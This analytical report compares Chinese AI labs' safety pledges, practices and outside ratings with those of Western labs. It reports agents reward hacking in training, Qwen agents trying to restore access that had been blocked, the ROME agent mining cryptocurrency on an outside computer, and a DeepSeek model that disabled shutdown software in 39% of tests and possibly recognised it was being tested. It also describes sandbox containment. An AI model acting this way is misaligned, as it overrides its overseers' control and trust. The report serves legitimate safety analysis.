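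The Chinese pledge is more demanding in two respects. A signatory has to name the person responsible for safety, which would make it easier to establish who approved a release. It also has to take precautions when it publishes a model's weights, a decision the Seoul text doesn't single out. But companies can choose which precautions are appropriate, so it is hard to imagine a release that would clearly break this promise.

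Singer suggested that red lines were missing because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That seems plausible for December 2024, though the Shanghai AI Lab's template, which includes explicit red lines, followed just seven months later.

A revised text followed in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that it kept the first five promises unchanged and added a seventh on international cooperation. The important change was to the sixth, which had committed companies to assessing "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications such as AI agents. It now commits them to assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios, which it does not specify. The new wording is more relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, but the revision removed the pledge's only phrase that came close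 to addressing loss of control.

### What the AIIA did after the signing

In March 2025, CAICT, which runs the AIIA's secretariat, began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the pledge. It reports that 18 companies disclosed their practices that July, covering all six of the original promises. A public website summarises 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the disclosures fairly generic, with little detail on what each company does.

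CAICT said it would also use testing to put the pledge into practice. So far the AIIA has run a safety benchmark that covers content security, data security and ethics. In its account of the industry's efforts, CAICT describes this benchmark as a way of maintaining compliance. All the examples it gives of tests for dangerous capabilities are from abroad, including METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AIIA checked its signatories with the existing benchmark alone, it would learn very little about how they handle catastrophic risk.

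The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-supported coalition of research institutions, also backed the revised pledge. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the association had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025, so it could hardly have supervised 22 companies.

This follow-up is still more organised than what the Seoul signatories receive. Compliance with the Seoul commitments is tracked mainly by outsiders such as METR and the Future of Life Institute, which companies have no obligation to answer. CAICT is at least backed by a ministry, and it got most signatories of the Chinese pledge to submit something within about seven months.

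The pledge could also become the basis for regulation. Singer notes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and drew up an earlier industry pledge, and that their recommendations later formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators did the same with the current pledge, companies would need to have safety teams and test their models before release. Regulators would still have to write the thresholds for catastrophic risk.

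### Whether DeepSeek left the pledge

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments in July 2025, but the Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek under the July 2025 text, alongside Zhipu and Alibaba.

The text resolves most of the conflict. CnAISDA's members present the new version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which lists no company as a signatory. DeepSeek is therefore absent, but so are Alibaba and every other company. The institute's own notes date DeepSeek's signature to 2024. Concordia AI reported that the five newcomers joined the original 17 companies, so DeepSeek had not withdrawn.

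CAICT said it would implement the new version with the companies that had already signed. This makes the institute's listing understandable, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek agreed to the revised wording. It is most accurate to say that DeepSeek signed in December 2024 and remained a signatory, and that there was no separate signing in July 2025.

A reader commenting on the article by Elmgren and colleagues goes further and claims that DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed their practices that month. That is plausible, since 18 companies did, but a reader's comment is weak evidence that DeepSeek was one of them.

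### Western labs published frameworks, then weakened them

American companies have a much better record of publishing frameworks. Nine of the eleven American signatories had done so by December 2025. Some had started before the Seoul summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first frameworks to September 2023. A Californian law signed in autumn 2025 now requires them, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI already had frameworks when it was signed, so the law can't have been their original reason for adopting them.

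Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence of restraint by itself. xAI's framework defines a catastrophic misuse event as one causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and lists safeguards such as filters on user requests and model answers. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, it doesn't specify how exceeding a threshold would trigger or change these safeguards. xAI could therefore follow the framework and still have no rule for when to stop a launch.

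The institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some made pausing depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's framework, for example, accounts for competition by letting the company adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other developers' systems already create. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers', and the overall risk of severe harm must not increase. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

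Anthropic's retreat came with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The institute's reviewers assessed version 3.2 and urged the company to reverse the retreat. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has since reached version 3.4.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The missing Chinese frameworks have some practical importance here because, without published thresholds, an American lab has little idea when Zhipu or DeepSeek would consider a model too dangerous, and it can use that uncertainty as a reason not to stop.

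These conditions may not be compatible with the Seoul commitments. A signatory may change its approach if it explains why, but its promise not to deploy a model whose risks it can't control has no exception for competition. The four Western companies published their safety rules as promised, but later backed away from the duty to stop when they can't control the risks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI apparently never published such rules.

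Mistral, Europe's best-known lab, did no better than the Chinese signatories. It signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by mid-2026, even though it also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The contrast is therefore mainly between the large American companies and most other signatories, with Cohere, G42 and Naver as exceptions.

### Whether companies were leaving it to the state

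Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to choose their own thresholds and publish them. This is hard to reconcile with Nathan Labenz's guess that Chinese companies leave the setting of standards to the government. If the three had thought it improper to set their own thresholds, they could have stayed out, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did.

The Chinese signatories may have expected Beijing to help define their risk thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should set these thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. A Chinese company could have signed believing that regulators would soon specify which capabilities were intolerable, and then waited for them to do so. Regulators have since described the dangers in increasing detail but have not set such limits. The company would still owe the public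 an explanation of how it assesses its models in the meantime, which it could have published without discussing the government's role.

Chinese institutions have also told companies to do this work themselves. Signatories of the domestic pledge promise to set their own baselines and disclose how they govern safety. In its January 2026 report, CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, advises developers to adopt criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. For more ordinary limits, such as those on personal information, content and intellectual property, it cites Alibaba. CAICT evidently accepts companies writing their own frameworks, though it gives no Chinese example of one for frontier risks.

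A narrower version of Labenz's explanation fits the evidence better. Chinese companies may be willing to disclose safety practices when a domestic institution asks, but feel little obligation to keep a promise made at a foreign summit. Eighteen companies answered CAICT within months, while Zhipu had published no framework two years after Seoul. But the two tasks were also very different, since a generic description of safety practices requires little of a company, while a published threshold could one day force it to withhold a product. Companies might have avoided publishing thresholds no matter who asked.

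The failure of Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI to publish frameworks may not need a specifically Chinese explanation. Three of the six signatories from outside the United States and China published one. If each of the three Chinese companies had independently had the same 50% chance of publishing, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of them did. At the American rate of nine in eleven, that chance would be about 0.6%. The Chinese companies' record is strikingly different from the Americans', but its difference from the other signatories' could easily be a coincidence, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

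Zhipu's case also counts against the view that a leader's worry is enough to make a company act on safety. Zhang Peng supported a ban on superintelligence, and his company promised in Seoul to set limits for its own models. He could have published a framework without waiting for a regulator, as several companies with much less worried leaders did. Either his concern was mainly about systems far beyond Zhipu's current models, or other demands on the company took priority. Preparing for the stock-market listing may have been one of those demands, but the framework was already almost a year overdue when the shares began trading.

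## What Chinese labs test and publish

Five of ten leading Chinese developers publish safety evaluations, according to an episode of The Cognitive Revolution that draws on Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2026). The labs' published work mostly covers whether a model refuses unsafe requests. A few disclosures are more relevant to catastrophic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba have described AI agents that cheat or act without permission, and Moonshot has published a score for how well one of its models can hack.

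### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 and a detailed safety evaluation that September, when the R1 paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. In the safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers acknowledge that sharing a model openly creates a risk of misuse. They then cover five subjects:

1. the risk control system, a set of checks outside the model that DeepSeek runs on its official service;
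2. a comparison with other leading models on six public safety benchmarks;
3. DeepSeek's own test questions, sorted by type of risk;
4. safety in different languages;
5. resistance to jailbreaks.

DeepSeek scored R1 both with and without the risk control system. The scores for other companies' models include the effect of any filters their makers had added, so the fair comparison is with R1's scores with its filters on. But someone who downloads R1 and runs it privately doesn't get the filters, so the scores without them are a better guide to how the model would respond to an attacker.

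Like the filing tests, all five parts concern R1's answers to unsafe requests. None of them examines how much R1 could help an attacker if it complied.

The filing rules give DeepSeek a reason to test and filter its public chatbot, but they don't require it to publish the results. Peer review may have encouraged publication, since referees can ask authors to address safety. DeepSeek published the results eight months after it released the weights, so it is unclear whether it ran these tests before the release, when a bad result could still have changed its decision.

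### DeepSeek's cheating agents

DeepSeek's 2026 work on reward hacking is more relevant to loss of control. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what the measure was meant to reward. For example, a model learning to repair software might earn a reward whenever the program passes a set of tests. If the model can edit the tests, it can earn the reward without repairing anything.

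*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. During training, the model attempts a task in a sandbox, where it can read files, run commands and use tools. The training software then scores the attempt, for instance by the share of tests passed, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that gets a high score by cheating will therefore tend to cheat more often.

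The researchers call agents' activity untrustworthy, because an agent may damage files, use up computing resources or interfere with the system. DeepSeek limits the danger in several ways:

- It keeps the sandboxes on a separate network from the trusted machines used for training, with only one permitted route between them.
- It can set different network rules for each task, so that an agent can reach one online library of software packages but not another.
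- It offers small virtual machines for security tasks, because they isolate an agent better than the lighter containers it uses for ordinary programming.
- It analyses misbehaviour and restricts agents' access in response.

One unit of the platform runs about three million sandboxes on a typical day, or roughly 35 new ones a second. People could inspect only a tiny fraction of that activity, so most of the containment has to be automatic.

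DeepSeek also lets agents manage computing resources through the same interface its staff use. An authorised agent can create a project within a larger one, pass on part of its computing quota and grant permissions to others. It can't grant a permission it lacks or exceed the larger project's limits. These rules prevent an agent from simply giving itself more authority, but the harm it could do still depends on the authority people first gave it.

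Huang and colleagues report that the platform mitigates reward hacking, but the measured results in their abstract concern speed and memory use. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) gives the problem more emphasis, reporting that agents were already learning to exploit loopholes instead of solving tasks as intended.

The rules for public AI services don't cover this work because they exclude a lab's internal training. DeepSeek also has a strong engineering reason to do it, since a model that cheats learns less about the task, and an agent that crashes a shared machine can ruin other agents' work. The same measures would also help against a loss of control, because the escapes from test environments that TC260 describes in its 2026 framework are reward hacking with consequences outside the lab.

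DIGITIMES describes the paper as Liang Wenfeng's latest. He is the last of more than 100 authors, so his authorship is weak evidence that he worries about agents escaping control. The paper does show that his lab can do practical work on one of the dangers of AGI, even though he never raised those dangers with his investors.

### Alibaba's two safety teams

Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which is responsible for the model itself, and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. A downloaded Qwen model includes its safety training but not the filters on Alibaba's servers.

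Alibaba described measures of both kinds in an April 2025 report written with a standards institute under the industry ministry. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the safety chapter, Alibaba trains the model on examples of good answers and teaches it to prefer some answers to others, using data adapted to Chinese regulations and culture. It also uses Constitutional AI, a method that guides the model's behaviour with written principles, in this case safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance.

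Alibaba says it does extensive internal red-teaming before deployment. It built two tools for this. Moyu simulates attacks on a model in realistic conditions, and RedChain automatically generates attacks in several languages, several media or over several turns of a conversation.

Once a service is running, Alibaba checks each user's question against a library of common questions. If it matches one, the user gets an answer the company approved in advance. If it doesn't, the system screens both the question and the model's answer for harmful or non-compliant content. Alibaba adapted its question filter from one Meta had published, and says its version wrongly blocks fewer harmless questions.

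Pre-approved answers work well for keeping a chatbot within the rules on politically sensitive subjects, where officials can predict many of the questions. They are much less useful against someone planning an attack, who would ask unusual questions and rephrase them after a refusal. The red-teaming tools could help if Alibaba used them to check whether its models assist with weapons. But AI Safety in China found that the company's practices focused mostly on compliance with Chinese rules and that the report didn't discuss catastrophic risk.

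Alibaba also assigns each application a risk level based on its industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience. An application that could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or economic stability counts as high-risk and receives more oversight. The levels mainly reflect how a model is used, so a shopping assistant could be rated low-risk even if its underlying model had a dangerous capability, unless Alibaba counted that capability among the technical features.

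Alibaba has since published Qwen3Guard, a set of models for screening prompts and answers that other developers can add to their own products. In November 2026 it announced measures against weapons and hacking risks in Qwen4-Max, the first time it had clearly named such risks in a safety claim.

### Alibaba's agent incident

The Qwen team also found reward hacking in its own training, according to its technical report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model. Agents learned to fix software by practicing on faults that the developers of public projects had already fixed, so an agent could sometimes cheat by finding the correct repair in the project's later history. The team removed the links to that history. Later in training, agents tried to restore the links or download the project again, and the team had to block access more strictly.

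In a more serious case, ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, connected to an outside computer on its own and began mining cryptocurrency before security systems caught and stopped it. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports this in its summary of a Reuters investigation covering more than 200 documents.

The incident is a small example of the behaviour that makes people fear losing control of AI. The agent used resources for a purpose nobody had given it and reached an outside computer before security systems stopped it. But Reuters found no sign that an agent running on a Chinese model had escaped online or evaded a shutdown. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't prove that an agent wants money, since training can reinforce strange actions that have little to do with the task.

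The Interim Measures don't require companies to report accidents inside the lab, so Alibaba disclosed more than it had to. The disclosure makes Alibaba look worse than labs that have reported no such incident, but those labs may have had incidents they missed or kept quiet about. Alibaba's security staff caught the accident and its researchers described it publicly, which is some evidence of good practice.

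### Zhipu's answers about its internal work

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its July 2026 index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The survey had 34 questions, including three about internal deployment, which is a lab's use of its own models for work such as research and programming.

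The reviewers credited Zhipu with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing risks from internal deployment. They also noted some safety research built into its products and considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. The filing procedure doesn't cover internal deployment, so Zhipu's arrangements for it address a gap in the state's rules.

This evidence is modest, however, because Zhipu answered the questions itself and the institute did not inspect its systems. The mistaken report that Zhipu had published a safety framework may have come from its answer to an earlier survey. The reviewers also found no clear governance structure, so it isn't known who at Zhipu could act if an internal model misbehaved. Zhipu's decision to hold back the GLM-5.4 weights until it has completed safety measures is easier to check.

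No rule required Zhipu to answer an American nonprofit. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers, or its leaders may care more about safety than their rivals do. Zhang Peng signed the call to ban superintelligence, which fits the second explanation, but Zhipu is also newly listed in Hong Kong and benefits from appearing responsible.

### Moonshot's limit on hacking

Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K3 together with the model's weights and parts of the software it runs on, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot made its most important safety disclosure in October 2026, when it announced that before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it had deliberately weakened the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

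Moonshot found that material on hacking and research into software vulnerabilities had got into both mid-training, which comes between initial training on general text and final tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. It removed the material from both stages and kept general programming skills, according to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

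Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not undergone these measures. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody outside the company has verified the results.

If the score is the share of tasks completed, the measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still completed about four in five tasks. It also did better than the previous Kimi model, so anyone who downloads it gets a more capable hacking tool than before, though a weaker one than Moonshot could have released.

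Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because this limit is relative to other models, it allows Moonshot to publish a very dangerous model as long as a more capable one exists elsewhere, and it rises whenever a competitor advances. The limit also restricts Moonshot little for now, since British government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

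The method still suits open weights better than a filter on the company's servers does. A user can switch off a filter or train a model to stop refusing, but can't as easily restore knowledge that the model never learned. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could try to teach it, but that would take considerably more work than defeating a refusal.

A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have removed the data during training, before the proposal became public, so the draft can't have been the original reason for the decision unless officials warned the company in advance. It may have influenced when and how prominently Moonshot announced the decision.

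The figures are also a rare case of a Chinese lab publishing what its model can do for an attacker. Moonshot has no comparable figure on record for biological or chemical weapons.

### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed, which develops its models, and Douyin, its Chinese video platform. Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, heads the department. According to TechNode, it grew out of a data team formed in 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and evaluating quality.

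Most of these tasks are meant to improve models. They could also contribute to safety, since the people who choose the training data could remove material on pathogens or, as Moonshot did, on hacking. But there is no report that ByteDance has given the department this task or that the department can delay a release. Wang's background suggests a concern with content and users, which fits the broad meaning of *anquan*. The change gives data and safety a more senior place in the company, but it is weak evidence that ByteDance is doing more about catastrophic risk.

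### What was required and what was chosen

The table sorts the main practices by whether a rule required them. The likely reasons in the last column are inferences, because companies seldom explain why they adopt a safety measure.

| Practice | Main risk | Required by a rule? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and filters for public chatbots, all four companies | Prohibited content, some misuse | Yes | Getting and keeping approval |
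| DeepSeek's publication of its R1 evaluation | Harmful content, misuse | No | Scientific reputation, perhaps peer review |
| DeepSeek's and Alibaba's work on reward hacking | Loss of control, indirectly | No | Better training |
| Alibaba's extra controls in finance, education and healthcare | Harm or violations in those industries | Partly | Customers who must follow industry rules |
| Qwen3Guard | Harmful content | No | Attracting developers to Qwen |
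| Disclosure of the ROME incident | Loss of control | No | Choice of the researchers or the company |
| Zhipu's survey answers | Loss of control, weak governance | No | Reputation, perhaps its leaders' concern |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking data | Cyberattack | Not when it trained the model | Own choice, perhaps expecting new rules |
| ByteDance's data and safety department | Poor data, probably harmful content | No | Model development |

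State rules explain well why Chinese labs test the content their models produce. But AI Safety in China reported that the national standards focus on current harms, and these standards give a company no reason to measure its models' hacking ability or study how its agents cheat.

The practices most relevant to catastrophic risk were mostly voluntary, so they are hard to attribute to regulation. Several also helped the business, which makes it difficult to credit leaders' beliefs instead. DeepSeek would need to control reward hacking even if its leaders weren't concerned about loss of control, and Alibaba would want to stop an agent from wasting its computers on cryptocurrency. Moonshot's removal of hacking data is harder to explain as ordinary engineering because it reduced one of the model's capabilities.

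The Future of Life Institute was less generous, attributing the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It used the same sentence for all three, although they differ a good deal. The judgment fits Alibaba's 2025 report much better than it fits Zhipu's survey answers, which no Chinese rule required. The index doesn't cover Moonshot.

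### Missing tests of dangerous capabilities

The largest gap in the public record is in testing for biological and chemical weapons risks. A useful test would measure how much more a model helps a person with a difficult step, such as correcting a failed laboratory procedure, than a search engine does. It would use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because an attacker could make one from published weights. DeepSeek's R1 evaluation has no part devoted to biological or chemical weapons, and Alibaba's announcement about Qwen4-Max describes training but gives no results from such a test. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers failed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu on risk assessment, the category that includes such tests.

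The companies may still have run tests that they haven't published. Publishing a detailed biological test could show attackers where a model is most useful. Moonshot must have trained, or at least kept, a version of its model without the limits on hacking to make its comparison. Other labs may well make similar comparisons without publishing the results.

Some evidence that Chinese companies privately pay attention to AI safety has come out indirectly. DeepSeek described its defences against cheating agents in a paper mainly about computing infrastructure, which a reader looking for a safety report could easily miss. Labenz learned of a large Chinese technology company, which he doesn't name, that has an AI agent read American discussions of AI safety every day and write a report on them. This doesn't show that the company tests its own models, but it is almost certainly aware of the risks.

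Private testing deserves only limited credit. A lab with reassuring results could publish the overall finding without dangerous details, as Moonshot did for hacking, so not publishing is evidence that a lab has no reassuring results, though only mild evidence, because Chinese labs face less pressure at home to publish. Without published results, people abroad who download the weights have to run their own tests or trust the lab.

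### Outside review before release

Filing is a form of outside review, though the officials' tests are secret. According to The Cognitive Revolution, companies deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily, so officials may know much more about the companies' safety work than the public does. But outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator has ever asked a lab about a dangerous capability and received a worrying answer.

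CAICT also runs safety assessments, and it opened the first round for 2026 by inviting companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies choose whether to register, so a lab that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT has also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China reported.

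None of this amounts to a review before a lab publishes a model's weights. Such a review would require an independent tester who had access to the model while the lab could still decide not to release it, and who was free to report a bad result. The institute's survey included six questions on outside testing before deployment. None of the four labs has published a report from an independent tester who examined a model for catastrophic risks before its release.

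### Whistleblower policies

The institute found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and urged all three to establish and publicise a policy. Such a policy would set out where employees can report a hidden test result or a dangerous shortcut, who would investigate, and how the company would protect them from retaliation. The companies may have internal complaint systems that they don't publish, but employees would still need to know that their company's system covered AI safety and that they wouldn't be fired for using it.

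A published policy doesn't guarantee this either. The reviewers considered Meta's written policy reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

In March 2025, a group of Chinese scholars led by Zhou Hui added a whistleblower article to its draft AI law, according to AI Safety in China. The article would require developers to set up internal reporting systems and government departments to open their own channels. It would also forbid retaliation and specifically protect people who report that a company has deliberately distorted safety assessment results. The draft has no official status, so companies still decide whether to create a reporting channel and publish it.

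## How outside evaluators score Chinese and Western labs

Outside evaluators rate the Chinese labs well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind overall. The gap is wide for published work on catastrophic risk but almost disappears for everyday harms. Government testers found that Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and that two of the Chinese models did not refuse complex hacking tasks. On loss of control, a Beijing company found that a DeepSeek model often disabled software meant to shut it down.

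### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its July 2026 edition covers five American companies, three Chinese companies, and Mistral of France. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and press reports. Some came from a survey, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer.

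Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) and follow absolute standards, so one company's grade does not depend on how the others do. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

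| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
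| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. Each grade is based on at most seven opinions, so the 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

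All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests. For biological and chemical risks, the institute found no test results for DeepSeek's V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment because Zhipu presented it only as a measure of ability. Anthropic, by contrast, had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7.

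The experts also criticized the leading companies in this domain. No company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grade, C-, for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. This domain covers safety benchmark results, incident handling, privacy, the marking of AI-generated content and military use. The experts described Alibaba's benchmark results as "stronger than expected", while DeepSeek's and Mistral's were much worse than the other companies'.

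In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute saw promising steps at some companies below the top three and thought these could help close the gap. By July only Meta had risen. Zhipu had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba had stayed at D-. The institute had also added two indicators and one expert, so a small fall does not necessarily mean a company's conduct got worse.

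### How much of the national gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, roughly a D-. The five American companies average 1.78, roughly a C-, counting London-based Google DeepMind as American because of its owner. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the ranking, so the gap might mostly disappear without them, which can be checked from the scores.

| American companies included | Calculation | Average | Lead over the Chinese average |
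|---|---|---|---|
| All five | (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) ÷ 5 | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.65) ÷ 3 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Without Google DeepMind as well | (1.32 + 0.65) ÷ 2 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Excluding Anthropic and OpenAI shrinks the gap between American and Chinese labs' scores by about 44%. The gap mostly disappears only if Google DeepMind is also excluded, which leaves Meta and xAI as the American labs.

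The check also favors the Chinese companies, because it removes the best performers only from the Western side. With just eight companies, leaving out any one can shift an average considerably. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem, since the United States, China and Europe each had one company with a failing overall grade.

### How the index credits Chinese rules

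American companies make many voluntary safety promises, while Chinese companies make fewer and have more rules to follow. An index based only on promises would put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, from binding laws to drafts and policy guidance. The experts decided how much weight to give the rules, with no fixed number of points for any of them.

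The institute found almost nothing to credit in risk assessment, and no national regulation or finished standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI applications, but its regulation doesn't specify which risks to assess and doesn't apply to models from Zhipu in Beijing or from DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. A draft standard from Shanghai lists several dangerous capabilities, including deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons, but the evaluations it sets out for developers cover only help with cyberattacks.

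Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, gives a similar account. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, she said in an interview that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

The grades mostly fit the Future of Life Institute's view that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation. All three companies did best in current harms, where the state already regulates content, labelling and personal data. They failed in risk assessment and existential safety, where the state has set hardly any binding requirements. If the institute is right, Chinese regulation has raised standards for the risks it covers but done little about the others.

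But the pattern is not proof, because Mistral, which operates under European rules, failed the same two domains. A company can therefore fail them for reasons unrelated to China. The experts also slightly raised Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades for safety frameworks because both companies have dedicated safety teams. No binding rule requires such teams, though both companies had promised them in the Chinese industry pledge.

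The experts accused the three companies of "complete passivity" in their strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. That is a fair description of what the companies have published on the subject, because none has set out a plan of its own. But it is too strong as a description of their conduct, since Zhipu has measures for internal use and DeepSeek limits its agents.

### Chinese tests of Chinese models

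Other evaluators test models directly instead of grading companies on their documents. In China this work is scattered. The British and American governments have institutes that test frontier models, and CnAISDA, the coalition behind the revised industry pledge, describes itself as their Chinese counterpart. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

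Concordia AI has tried to fill part of this gap with a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers four catastrophic risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* argues that developers' own assessments are not standardised or independently verified, and that one-off outside tests don't track changes over time. The platform applies the same approach to Chinese and foreign models, so it could show whether they differ in safety better than an index of documents could. But the first report covers the third quarter of 2025, so it predates DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

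In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state institute, released evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated 11 of the 15 as a medium or high risk (nine medium and two high), three as low and one as controllable.

These ratings apparently concern the safety of models that write code, so they are most relevant to cyberattacks. CAICT tested no American models in this round, so the results can't show whether Chinese models are more or less safe than American ones. It also anonymised most of its results, so customers can't easily avoid the worst models, and the companies that made them face little pressure.

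CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often (a 200% increase) when testers tried to induce it. Without the starting rate, this could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and called this a new type of content security risk.

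It is unclear how much CAICT tests for loss of control. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that an update a year later reported only on hallucinations. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, later found that he had overlooked the tests of coding models, so CAICT had not narrowed its work as much as he first thought.

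The best Chinese evidence on loss of control comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing company with core members from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported the results. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

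The model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including blackmail scenarios and access to dangerous tools. TC260 had listed disabling shutdown scripts as a danger a month before the tests.

The difference between 39% and 2% suggests that the model usually follows a clear instruction about shutdown and fails mainly when nobody has given one. That is somewhat reassuring, but an operator can't foresee every situation that needs an instruction. Fangcun also cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

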